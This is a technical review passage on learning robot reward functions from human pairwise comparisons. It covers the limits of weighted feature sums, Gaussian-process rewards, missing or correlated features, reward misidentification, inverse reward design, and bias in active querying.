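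Merker and colleagues also compared these workload ratings with those from their earlier demonstration study. Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm by hand, but the difference in overall workload was not significant. The 12 participants in the comparison study gave no demonstrations. These came from a simulated teacher that ignored one feature completely, and a real person's neglect would probably be less clear-cut.

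### Letting a language model screen the questions

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) gives the language model a larger role. The reward is a weighted sum of named concepts, which for a driving route include safety, scenery and nearby charging stations. The person first describes what they want in ordinary language, and the language model turns this into several possible sets of weights. The closer a given w is to these sets on average, the higher its starting probability. The person's comparisons then update these probabilities through the usual answer model, while any explanations they add go back to the language model.

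To choose a question, the algorithm ranks pairs of routes by an uncertainty score and works down from the top. For each pair, it gives the language model the person's earlier comments about difficult questions and asks whether the person could answer this one. It uses the first pair that the model predicts the person could answer.

Screening is needed partly because the score tends to favour questions the person can't answer. The score is the probability that the person picks the worse route, averaged over the sampled weights. It is highest when the person would be undecided whatever their weights. Information gain subtracts this kind of uncertainty. In the routing task, the simulated person could answer about 64 per cent of all questions, but only 43 per cent of those the score ranked highest.

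Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best screener of the five models tested, approved 72 per cent of answerable questions and 38 per cent of unanswerable ones. At those rates, out of 100 top-ranked questions, it would approve about 31 of the 43 answerable ones and 22 of the other 57. About 59 per cent of the approved questions would then be answerable, close to the 58 per cent that Mahmud and colleagues measured.

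Screening helps only if the model approves answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Mistral 7B, a small model, approved 65 per cent of the answerable routing questions and 70 per cent of the unanswerable ones, so its screening would have slightly increased the share of unanswerable questions.

The person's instructions had a larger effect on the weights. They fixed the direction of w so well that the angle to the true weights hardly changed as comparisons came in. But in a household task with five comparisons, GPT-4o-mini inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions, and the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible by 3.90, compared with 1.40 for a method that used comparisons alone. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes than these models from 2024. All the people were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real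 people's explanations.

*MAPLE* still relies on comparisons to correct the language model. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) instead learns the reward entirely from people's spoken or written comments on one trajectory at a time.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can explain their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When explaining their choices, none of them mentioned the pair's position, and they cited differences that didn't exist.

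Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written replies and then justify their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice. People failed to report the switch in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also judged their own weights more accurately than did observers who had seen all their choices.

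Many participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The results give less support to the weighted sum itself, since only 40 per cent of participants weighed all the attributes in full and the rest took shortcuts.

The two results are compatible because Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text without a list of criteria, while Morris and colleagues showed people the attributes and their values. A question about two drives falls between these cases, because the robot can list the features but the person has to judge their values by watching. People can be poor at this even with familiar behaviour. In a driving-simulator experiment in Basu's thesis, participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and mistakenly believed it was theirs.

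A correct reason can also mislead the robot if the feature's name doesn't match its formula. In Merker and colleagues' kitchen test, a robot arm carried a knife past a stove, and the "stove" feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop. A person who wants the knife further from the stove probably means the whole appliance, but the gripper could pass close to its edge and still score well.

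These studies provide little evidence about whether the listed features include people's actual reasons. Basu and colleagues' participants could choose one of seven features or decline to answer. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each of eight flight features as relevant or not, so it could not give any other reason. Merker and colleagues told participants the four goals before they began. Someone who disliked one of Basu's drives because it was jerky might have named speed as the nearest match, and the algorithm would then have put more probability on a wrong weight than if the person had not been asked for a reason.

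## What can a weighted sum of fixed features not express?

Suppose a car drives down the middle of an empty lane at a steady speed of 1.1. In a second drive, the car follows the same line, but its speed jumps between 0.9 and 1.1 at every time step. Most passengers would hate the second drive, but all four features in the Driver simulator have the same values for both. In each drive, the car stays in the lane, points straight ahead and keeps clear of other cars, and the speed feature, (v − 1)², is 0.01 at either speed.

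If φ(A) = φ(B), then w·φ(A) = w·φ(B) for every w. A learner with these features therefore can't learn a preference for the steady drive, however many questions it asks. It would need a new feature to represent that preference. Other preferences depend only on quantities the engineer listed, but in ways a weighted sum can't represent.

### Different drives with the same features

Pairs like this are common. A drive of five steps has ten controls, and the engineer's formulas reduce them to four numbers. The controls can usually still vary in six directions without changing those four numbers. Most drives therefore have the same features as many other drives.

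Both scoring rules give such a pair the same score as one drive shown twice. Volume removal gives it the highest score, while a learner that uses information gain will never choose it if any other question has a positive score.

*Asking Easy Questions* uses a question of this kind as its example of a hard one, because the person is equally likely to give either answer. That is true of a simulated person who judges only by the features, but a real passenger might find it very easy to choose between a steady drive and a jerky one. Even if the passenger picked the steady drive 100 times in a row, which has a probability of only about 1 in 10³⁰ under the model, the learner's posterior would not change.

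Naming a feature in the question can make more pairs uninformative. The robot in Merker and colleagues' study assumes that people judge only by the features it names, so it learns nothing from two trajectories that match on those features, even if they differ on others in its list.

### Features that move together

Two features on the list can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop on a table, and the two features are the cup's distance from the laptop as it crosses and the cup's height above the table, both in metres. If every available route passes directly over the laptop, the two features are always equal, and the answers depend only on the sum of their weights.

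Suppose the person cares only about the laptop, with w = (0.8, 0). The weights (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) give each answer the same probability as w does. With a uniform prior, more answers narrow the posterior to all the allowed weights that add up to 0.8. The estimate is the mean of these, (0.4, 0.4), which predicts the person's answers as well as the true weights do.

Now somebody moves the laptop to a shelf one metre above the table. A cup that passes directly underneath at height h is 1 − h from the laptop, so its learned reward is 0.4(1 − h) + 0.4h = 0.4 at every height. A route a metre below the laptop therefore earns the same learned reward as one that almost touches it. The person's own reward is 0.8 for the first route and nearly zero for the second.

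*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls this kind of failure reward misidentification. The learned reward does well on held-out comparisons because they come from the same source as the training data. The reward fails when the robot optimises it and reaches situations where the correlations in that data no longer hold.

The gap between predicting answers and knowing the weights is general. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, studied a learner that receives pairs at random from a fixed source. If people never err, the learner can predict further answers from that source after a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of features. But for many sources, it can't recover the weights from any practical number of comparisons. If people sometimes err, even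 prediction can take exponentially many comparisons when the source keeps supplying nearly tied pairs. The error limit proved by Zhu and colleagues doesn't rule out this failure to recover the weights, because it averages the error over the compared pairs.

Ge and colleagues also proved that a learner that can choose any pair can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers. But a robot can compare only the routes available to it. While the laptop is on the table, none of those routes separates distance from height. Once the laptop is on the shelf, routes at different heights become informative because the remaining candidate weights rank them differently. The robot can then correct its estimate, but only if it is still asking questions.

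### A preferred speed

The Driver feature (v − 1)² has a preferred speed of 1 built in. If the engineer had used speed, v, as the feature instead, the reward wv would always rise with speed if w were positive and fall if w were negative, so the best speed would be either the highest or the lowest available.

A person who likes a speed of 0.8 will choose it over both 0.5 and 1.1. The first choice favours a positive weight w on speed and the second favours a negative one equally, so together they make w = 0 the most probable value. After 100 such pairs of answers, w = 1 is about a tenth as probable as w = 0. More answers of this kind therefore strengthen the wrong conclusion that speed doesn't matter to this person.

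An engineer who foresees this can supply both features. The reward −a(v − 1)² + bv has its maximum at v = 1 + b/(2a), so the answers can now change the preferred speed. For example, setting b to −0.4a gives a preferred speed of 0.8.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. Someone may want at least two metres between cars and not care about any distance beyond that. If the feature is plain distance, a weighted sum makes going from one metre to two worth as much as going from eleven to twelve. The engineer can cap the feature at two metres, but then the threshold is two metres for everybody.

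A weighted sum also leaves out interactions, in which how much one feature is worth depends on another. Many people like to drive fast on a clear road and slowly near other cars. With speed and distance as separate features, going faster adds the same amount of reward in both situations, so no w fits these people. A feature that multiplies speed by distance would solve the problem. However, adding every square and pairwise product to a list of four features makes 14. By the earlier counting argument, the minimum information needed for an alignment of 0.95 then rises from about 7 bits to about 25.

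### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can fail to express a person's preferences even when they want every feature to be lower. Suppose a robot can take three routes past some obstacles, and the engineer scores each route on its length and its closeness to the obstacles, with lower scores being better.

| Route | Length | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
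| Long | 1 | 0 |

With penalties a on length and b on closeness, the middle route has a total penalty of 0.6(a + b). The lower of the other two totals is the smaller of a and b, which is never more than 0.5(a + b). The middle route therefore never has the lowest total, although many people would choose it. If someone prefers it to each of the other routes, no penalties fit both answers, and at least one answer has to be treated as a mistake.

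Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) found the same problem in a simple planning task with two obstacles in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*. Many of the best trade-offs between length and clearance were paths between the obstacles, but a weighted sum could select only a few of the worthwhile trade-offs, however finely they adjusted the weights. They propose minimising the largest weighted cost instead of the sum. In the example above, with equal weights, the largest cost is then 0.6 for the middle route and 1 for the others. This rule uses the same number of weights and can select any route that no other route beats on every cost, but finding the best path on a graph becomes NP-hard. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives another example, in which no weighted sum leads an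 indoor robot to take a path between obstacles.

### Replacing the weights with a Gaussian process

The main alternative to the weighted sum in this line of work keeps the engineer's features but lets the reward be almost any smooth function of them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020) writes the reward as R(ξ) = f(φ(ξ)) and learns f.

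A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the rewards of any finite list of trajectories follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two trajectories vary together. Bıyık and colleagues use

k(A, B) = exp(−θ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²),

with a correction that holds the reward at zero for one reference trajectory, since choices reveal only differences in reward. The number θ sets how quickly the link between two rewards fades as their features move apart. If speed is the only feature and θ is 10, the rewards at speeds of 0.8 and 0.9 have a correlation of 0.90. Between 0.8 and 0.5 the correlation is 0.41, and between 0.8 and 2.0 it is practically zero. (These figures put the reference far away, at a speed of 3.)

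The answer model has nearly the same S-shape as before:

P(A preferred) = F((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2σ)),

where F is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how noisy the person is. After N answers, the algorithm has to estimate the rewards of the 2N trajectories in the questions. Bayes' rule multiplies their joint normal distribution by the probability of each answer, but the result is no longer normal. The algorithm therefore uses a Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable set of rewards and fits a normal distribution around it, using the curvature at that point to set the spread. The kernel then extends the estimate to trajectories that nobody has compared.

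If a person prefers a speed of 0.8 to both 0.5 and 1.1, and √2σ is 1, then after those two answers the Gaussian process's most probable reward is 0.53 at 0.8 and −0.10 at both other speeds. The reward is highest at the middle speed, a preference that no weight on v could represent.

At a speed of 2.0, however, the estimate is still zero, so 2.0 would rank above 1.1. Neither answer gives any information about speeds that high, so the estimate there is as uncertain as it was at the start. With a weighted sum, each answer affects the estimate across a feature's whole range, but with a Gaussian process it affects the estimate only near the trajectories that were compared. A Gaussian process therefore depends more on well-chosen questions.

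Bıyık and colleagues choose the questions by information gain, again subtracting the human's uncertainty from the robot's. The robot's uncertainty is the entropy of a choice with probability

F((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2σ² + g)),

where μ_A and μ_B are the estimated rewards and g is the variance of the gap between them. An approximate formula gives the human's uncertainty, so the algorithm doesn't have to draw sample functions for every pair. With the settings above and no answers yet, two trajectories with unrelated rewards score about 0.41 bits. For two trajectories with identical features, g is zero and so is the score.

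### Mini-golf with two features

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on a Fetch robot that hits a ball towards eight targets. Each of the ten participants gave the targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or even the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features.

A weighted sum of speed and angle is highest at a corner of the robot's range, such as the hardest possible shot as far to one side as the robot can aim, so the sum can't favour a target in the middle. An engineer could fix this by adding the distance to each of the eight targets as a feature, but would have to know where the targets are. The Gaussian process can represent any ranking of the targets using only speed and angle.

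Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions for testing. They then rated the best shot that each method had learned:

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

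The active Gaussian process did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The difference in prediction is small in absolute terms. Ten people answered five questions each, so 74 and 62 per cent are 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The ratings are stronger evidence, because they show that the robot learned shots people liked. But the weighted sum used only speed and angle, so it was bound to fail for anyone whose favourite target was in the middle. The study doesn't compare the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of features that suit the task.

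### What the flexibility costs

The simulations are a fairer test because the simulated people's true reward was sometimes a weighted sum of the features, and otherwise a quadratic function of them. In Driver and Tosser, these features were simple measurements, such as the distance to the nearest lane centre, without the hand-tuned bell curves. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned better and the weighted-sum model gave very uneven results. When it was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up within 200 questions.

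*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) added the Swimmer task, whose ten features were the body's raw angles, velocities and torques, averaged over time. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still did worse than the weighted sum after 200 questions.

Long feature lists are difficult because the kernel lowers the correlation between two trajectories' rewards with each feature on which they differ. If θ is 10 and two trajectories differ by 0.3 on one feature, their rewards have a correlation of 0.41. If they differ by 0.3 on all ten, the correlation is about 0.0001, so an answer about one trajectory reveals almost nothing about the other. With a smaller θ, each answer would be informative about less similar trajectories, but this assumes that the reward changes more slowly. The engineer's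 choice of units also determines which trajectories count as similar.

Choosing questions is also slow. With a stock of 1,000 trajectories, the algorithm took about 83 seconds per question. Bıyık and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 seconds with a variant for users who want only the best trajectory in a fixed setting. Each question includes the trajectory with the highest estimated reward so far, so the algorithm searches for only one other. The variant found good trajectories sooner than the full method in Driver and Swimmer, but the full method eventually overtook it in Driver, probably because the variant can neglect regions whose reward it underestimates.

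Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, also compared the two kinds of reward, for devices that assist a person's movement. Their features were eight measured effects on the user's body, and 30 simulated users answered the questions. At least 10 per cent of the weighted sum's predictions were always wrong, while the Gaussian process kept improving. The Gaussian process's error reached 10 per cent after about 413 questions on a test with many close comparisons, or about 50 on a moderately difficult one. Park and Collins drew the users' true rewards from a Gaussian process, which favoured that model, but it did about as well with users whose rewards came from three other families of nonlinear functions, with errors of 6 to 8 per cent after 1,000 questions.

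A more modest alternative is to give each person several sets of weights that they switch between, for example when they are in a hurry. Basu, Bıyık and others tried such a mixture in 2019, mainly with two sets. Within each set, the reward is still a weighted sum and has the same limits.

### The limit that remains

A Gaussian process can represent preferred middle values, so it can give the middle route past the obstacles the highest reward. It can also represent interactions and approximate thresholds with a steep but smooth curve. But the steady drive and the jerky one have the same feature values, and if φ(A) = φ(B), then f(φ(A)) = f(φ(B)) for every function f, so they still get the same reward. Park and Collins found that leaving out effects that mattered to their simulated users sharply increased the Gaussian process's errors.

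Features that vary together also remain a problem. While the laptop lies on the table, the answers cover only cases in which distance and height are equal, so a Gaussian process learns how reward changes along that line but very little about reward elsewhere. When the laptop moves to the shelf, the model is at least more uncertain about routes far from the line, but it still can't predict which of them the person prefers.

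Someone therefore still has to choose the inputs. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* makes this point about both Gaussian processes and mixtures, and Bıyık and colleagues accept it in their conclusion. Using the whole trajectory as the input would leave nothing out, but they consider this unrealistic in most cases because a trajectory contains too many numbers. They suggest learning the features and the reward function together instead.

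## What goes wrong when a feature is missing or irrelevant?

When a person judges driving trajectories by something that isn't on the feature list, their answers still change the weights on the listed features. The learner can fit those answers using only the listed features, and one of them may fit so well that the learner assigns nearly all its probability to a wrong reward function. An irrelevant feature can cause a similar error if it happens to correlate with something the person cares about.

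### A confident mistake

Suppose a passenger cares only about avoiding jerky motion, but the only feature is speed. The learner considers two weights on speed, +1 for liking it and −1 for disliking it, and starts by giving them equal probability. In every question, one of the two drives is faster by 0.5 and also jerkier.

The passenger always picks the smoother drive, which is also the slower one. The probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62, if the weight is −1, and 0.38 if it is +1. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and ten answers bring them to exp(5), or about 148 to 1.

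Now the robot has to choose between a slow, stop-and-go route and a smooth drive on a fast road. It picks the slow route, which this passenger would hate.

The learner can't detect the mistake from these answers, because the weight of −1 correctly predicts all ten and would predict any number of further answers about similar pairs. Only pairs in which the slower drive is the jerkier one would correct the mistake. Each answer about such a pair would divide the odds by 1.65, so ten would bring them back to even. But jerk isn't part of ψ, so neither volume removal nor information gain can select pairs on that basis.

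The link between speed and jerk can be imperfect. If the slower drive is the smoother one in 60 of 100 pairs, the odds still reach about 22,000 to 1. A learner that allowed every weight between −1 and 1 would settle on a weight near −0.8.

If speed and jerk are unrelated in the questions, the passenger picks the faster drive about half the time, so the answers look random. With the full range of weights available, the learner's weight on speed would settle near zero, which is correct, but the robot would still have learned nothing about jerk. With only +1 and −1 available, chance alone may make the learner strongly favor one of them. A split of 55 to 45 over 100 answers again gives odds of 148 to 1, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

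### Detecting that no weights fit

Bayes' rule compares the candidate weights only with one another, so a candidate can get a high probability merely because the others fit worse. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) added an estimate of whether any candidate explains the person's input, which in that work was pushing a robot arm to correct it as it moved.

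Suppose somebody pushes the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. If the push also moves the cup closer to the table, the usual update concludes that the person wants the cup near the table. Bobu and colleagues' method compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. It then estimates the person's consistency, β, as

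β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, and k is the number of joints, here seven. If the squared sizes of the two pushes are 10 and 9, β is 3.5. If they are 10 and 2, β is only 0.44, because most of the person's effort did nothing for the listed features and was probably meant for something else.

The data for turning β into a probability came from 12 people who were told to push the robot to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. Across estimates with different features on the robot's list, β was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the list left that feature out, the pushes still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that people didn't mean to teach.

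With the new method, the robot changes its weights in proportion to the probability that a push concerned a listed feature. Another 12 people tested this on four tasks, in which the arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method brought its motion significantly closer to the desired one than the usual update did (p = 0.001). In the other two, the methods performed equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better, which makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the push was for.

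### When a substitute explains the input

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot kept a joint probability distribution over β and the weights on three features: efficiency, distance to the table, and closeness to a laptop. The researchers allowed 19 directions for the weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand in four situations.

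- **Avoid the laptop, a listed feature:** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high β. Two came too close to the laptop, so β for all 12 together peaked at about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.
- **Avoid the person's body, which wasn't on the list:** The probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as the researchers had hoped.
- **Avoid the body from a different starting position:** Some of the demonstrations also happened to keep clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
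- **Stay close to the table, a listed feature:** The formula added up the distance at every point, so the best motion dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and their demonstrations looked like poor attempts. All 12 together still gave the right weights.

The third situation repeats the passenger's problem, but the missing feature involves a laptop instead of speed. The robot was highly confident because a listed feature explained the motion. In the fourth, the list contained the right feature, but its formula didn't match what people meant by staying close to the table, which lowered the robot's confidence in a single demonstration.

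Low confidence therefore has several possible causes, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose their actions. They consider it a bigger limitation that a flexible set of rewards may contain one that fits the input even when a feature is missing. So replacing the weighted sum with a neural network could make a missing feature harder to detect, at least until the robot has seen much more varied input.

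### What carries over to comparisons

Bobu and colleagues expect the principle to apply to other kinds of input, but they didn't test it on comparisons. For comparisons, β can multiply w·ψ in the answer model, as in *Asking Easy Questions*, and the learner can estimate β along with the weights.

Suppose the learner in the passenger example starts with equal probability on the two weights and on three values of β. After ten answers, the probabilities are:

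| | The slower drive wins all ten | Each drive wins five |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed is −1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| β = 0.1 (nearly random) | 0.2% | 58% |
| β = 1 | 0.9% | 42% |
| β = 10 (very decisive) | 98.9% | 0% |

Estimating β works when speed and jerk are unrelated. The estimate rules out a decisive passenger, and after 100 evenly split answers the probability of β = 0.1 would rise to 96 per cent. When speed and jerk are correlated, however, the estimate indicates that the passenger is very decisive about speed, and the learner's confidence in the wrong reward increases.

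The standard method already includes a rough version of this check. A longer weight vector w represents a person who chooses more consistently, so an estimated w that stays close to zero suggests that the features explain little of the person's choices. The alignment score ignores the length of w, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

A comparison also gives less evidence of a poor fit than a push or a demonstration does. A person can push an arm in many directions, and a single push can look wasteful under every choice of weights. But when a person compares two drives whose features differ, some w explains the answer whichever drive they pick. With four features whose weights can be positive or negative, some w fits any set of answers to the first four questions, as long as no ψ is a linear combination of the others, so a contradiction can appear only from the fifth answer on.

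Repeating a question could help distinguish a missing feature from careless answers. A passenger who judges by jerk will pick the same drive again, even if speed doesn't explain the choice, while somebody who answers at random will often switch. Real people fall in between. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. For some of the repeated pairs, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the same person's usual choice. Consistent answers wouldn't show whether the list lacks a feature or has the right one in the wrong form, such as plain speed for somebody who prefers a middle speed.

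### Irrelevant inputs

A feature that doesn't matter to the person is mostly harmless if it varies independently of the features that do. The learner needs more answers, but the feature's weight eventually settles near zero. Merker and colleagues' prior speeds this up by holding such weights near zero from the start. An irrelevant feature is more dangerous when it is correlated with a relevant one, as the cup's height was with its distance from the laptop.

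In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues tested how much this matters in three simulated robot tasks. They used a formula for the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons without error, and trained a neural network to learn a reward from them. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
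|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: touch a target with a two-part arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. Its true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network that learned the reward also received the joints' angles and speeds as inputs. In the training data, high reward was weakly correlated with fast joint movement, and the network learned to reward speed. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the arm's performance, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse the arm performed.

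In Feeding, the network misused a relevant input. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction but not to stop at the mouth. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A hand-designed feature measuring distance from the mouth would have prevented this error, because the distance is zero at the mouth and grows on both sides.

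The scratching task also benefited from a hand-designed feature. The robot had to touch the right spot, move along the skin and limit its force, all at once. More data and a larger network didn't help, even when the network received only relevant quantities, but adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched correctly improved performance dramatically.

These results favour short lists of well-chosen features, but a list can also be too short. In another test of Feeding, the robot succeeded in 97.3 per cent of trials when the reward network received every quantity that the preferences depended on. When some of those quantities were hidden, including what happened to the food, success fell to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0 per cent of trials without observing the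 hidden quantities, so the failure came from the learned reward.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, compares it to a failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct and the agents learned the wrong goal, whereas in Tien and colleagues' experiments the reward itself was wrong.

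### Why optimisation makes the error larger

When a robot optimises a learned reward, a trajectory can score highly either because it is good or because its learned reward is too high. The harder the robot searches, the more likely it is to find large overestimates, which often lie far from the trajectories the person compared.

In Reacher, the learned reward and the true reward ranked two arms in opposite orders. Under the learned reward, the spinning arm earned 45.0 and the arm trained on the true reward earned 3.4. Under the true reward, the spinning arm earned −42.7 and the other arm earned −5.6. Yet in the ordinary test data, the learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

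More comparisons from the same source didn't fix this. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent and success from 4 to 10 per cent, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they penalised the robot for straying from the kind of behaviour in the training data, as estimated by a second network. The robot exploited the penalty too, and did even worse. They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest version of the robot, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated the reward. The robot still performed poorly, even though test accuracy remained high.

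New comparisons can help if the list of hand-designed features contains the right one. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid speed, but its passenger actually dislikes jerk. When the robot starts taking slow, jerky routes, the passenger will reject them. If both features are on the list, those answers would shift weight from speed to jerk. With only speed on the list, they would push its weight back towards zero, and the robot would ignore speed instead of avoiding it.

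### Treating a written reward as evidence

The same problem arises when an engineer writes the whole reward, weights included. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Her test area has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, but the robot later comes across some.

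Their method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that worked well in her test area. If w̃ is the reward she wrote and w* is what she really wants, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(βw*·φ̃),

where φ̃ holds the feature totals that the written reward produces in the test area. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over w*. No route in the test area crosses lava, so the lava weight drops out of the formula and keeps its prior distribution. The robot doesn't take Alice's silence about lava to mean that she is indifferent to it.

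Being uncertain about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. If the lava weight is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, its average is zero, and a robot that plans with average weights will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives more importance to the bad possibilities, so the robot goes around the lava. However, it may also avoid new things that are harmless.

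If all the drives a comparison learner shows the person have the same value on some feature, its estimate of that feature's weight stays close to zero. The robot then behaves as if the person had said that the feature doesn't matter.

The robot also needs some way to detect lava. In the simpler experiments, it had an indicator for each type of ground, including lava. In the harder ones, it had no lava indicator but still avoided lava because lava looked different in its raw observations. If it had seen only a short list of features, with the same values for lava and dirt, it would have had no reason to be cautious.

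### Asking the engineer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) turns this into a series of questions. Alice is now teaching an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward includes only price, so the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has never penalised overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

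Further questions can reveal the gap. The algorithm offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stops but differ on price and overnight travel. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the second, so the algorithm learns that she dislikes flying overnight. Neither flight is the best available, so her answer shows how she ranks the less preferred options. The reward she finally wrote shows only which behaviour she considers best.

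The algorithm chooses its questions by information gain. They can be sets of complete rewards, or requests to set one to three weights while the others stay fixed. (*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on this method but uses only the sets of rewards, because of performance problems with the other kind.)

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated engineers, on flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects. They measured how well the learned reward worked in 100 new environments. After as few as five small questions, the method did better than one that inferred everything from a single choice among all the rewards. Actively chosen questions also did much better than random ones.

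In one experiment, the true reward included squares and products of the features. The algorithm could still learn it from questions about weighted sums of the features alone, as long as its set of possible rewards included the nonlinear terms. When that set contained only weighted sums, the algorithm's uncertainty still fell to a low level, but its choices in new environments were poor. A designer who stopped asking questions once uncertainty was low would have ended up with a bad reward.

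The questions also cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments where such features appear, but someone must first suspect that they matter.

### Can active questions do worse than random ones?

Active querying chooses the questions that would be most informative if the model were right. If the model is wrong, those questions can lead to a poor fit. For example, suppose we fit a straight line to y = x² for x between 0 and 1. If the true relationship were linear, the best places to measure would be the two ends. The line through those points is y = x, which has an average squared error of 1/30 over the whole range. Measurements spread evenly over the range would lead to y = x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, one-sixth as large. Repeating the measurements at the ends would not close this gap.

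*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in simulations of line fitting and of preference learning. In the preference-learning case, simulated people chose whether to accept gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. When the simulated people did follow it, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random, and both methods reached the same accuracy. When they instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, choosing questions by information gain led to systematically worse predictions. In general, the harm was greater when the model fitted worse.

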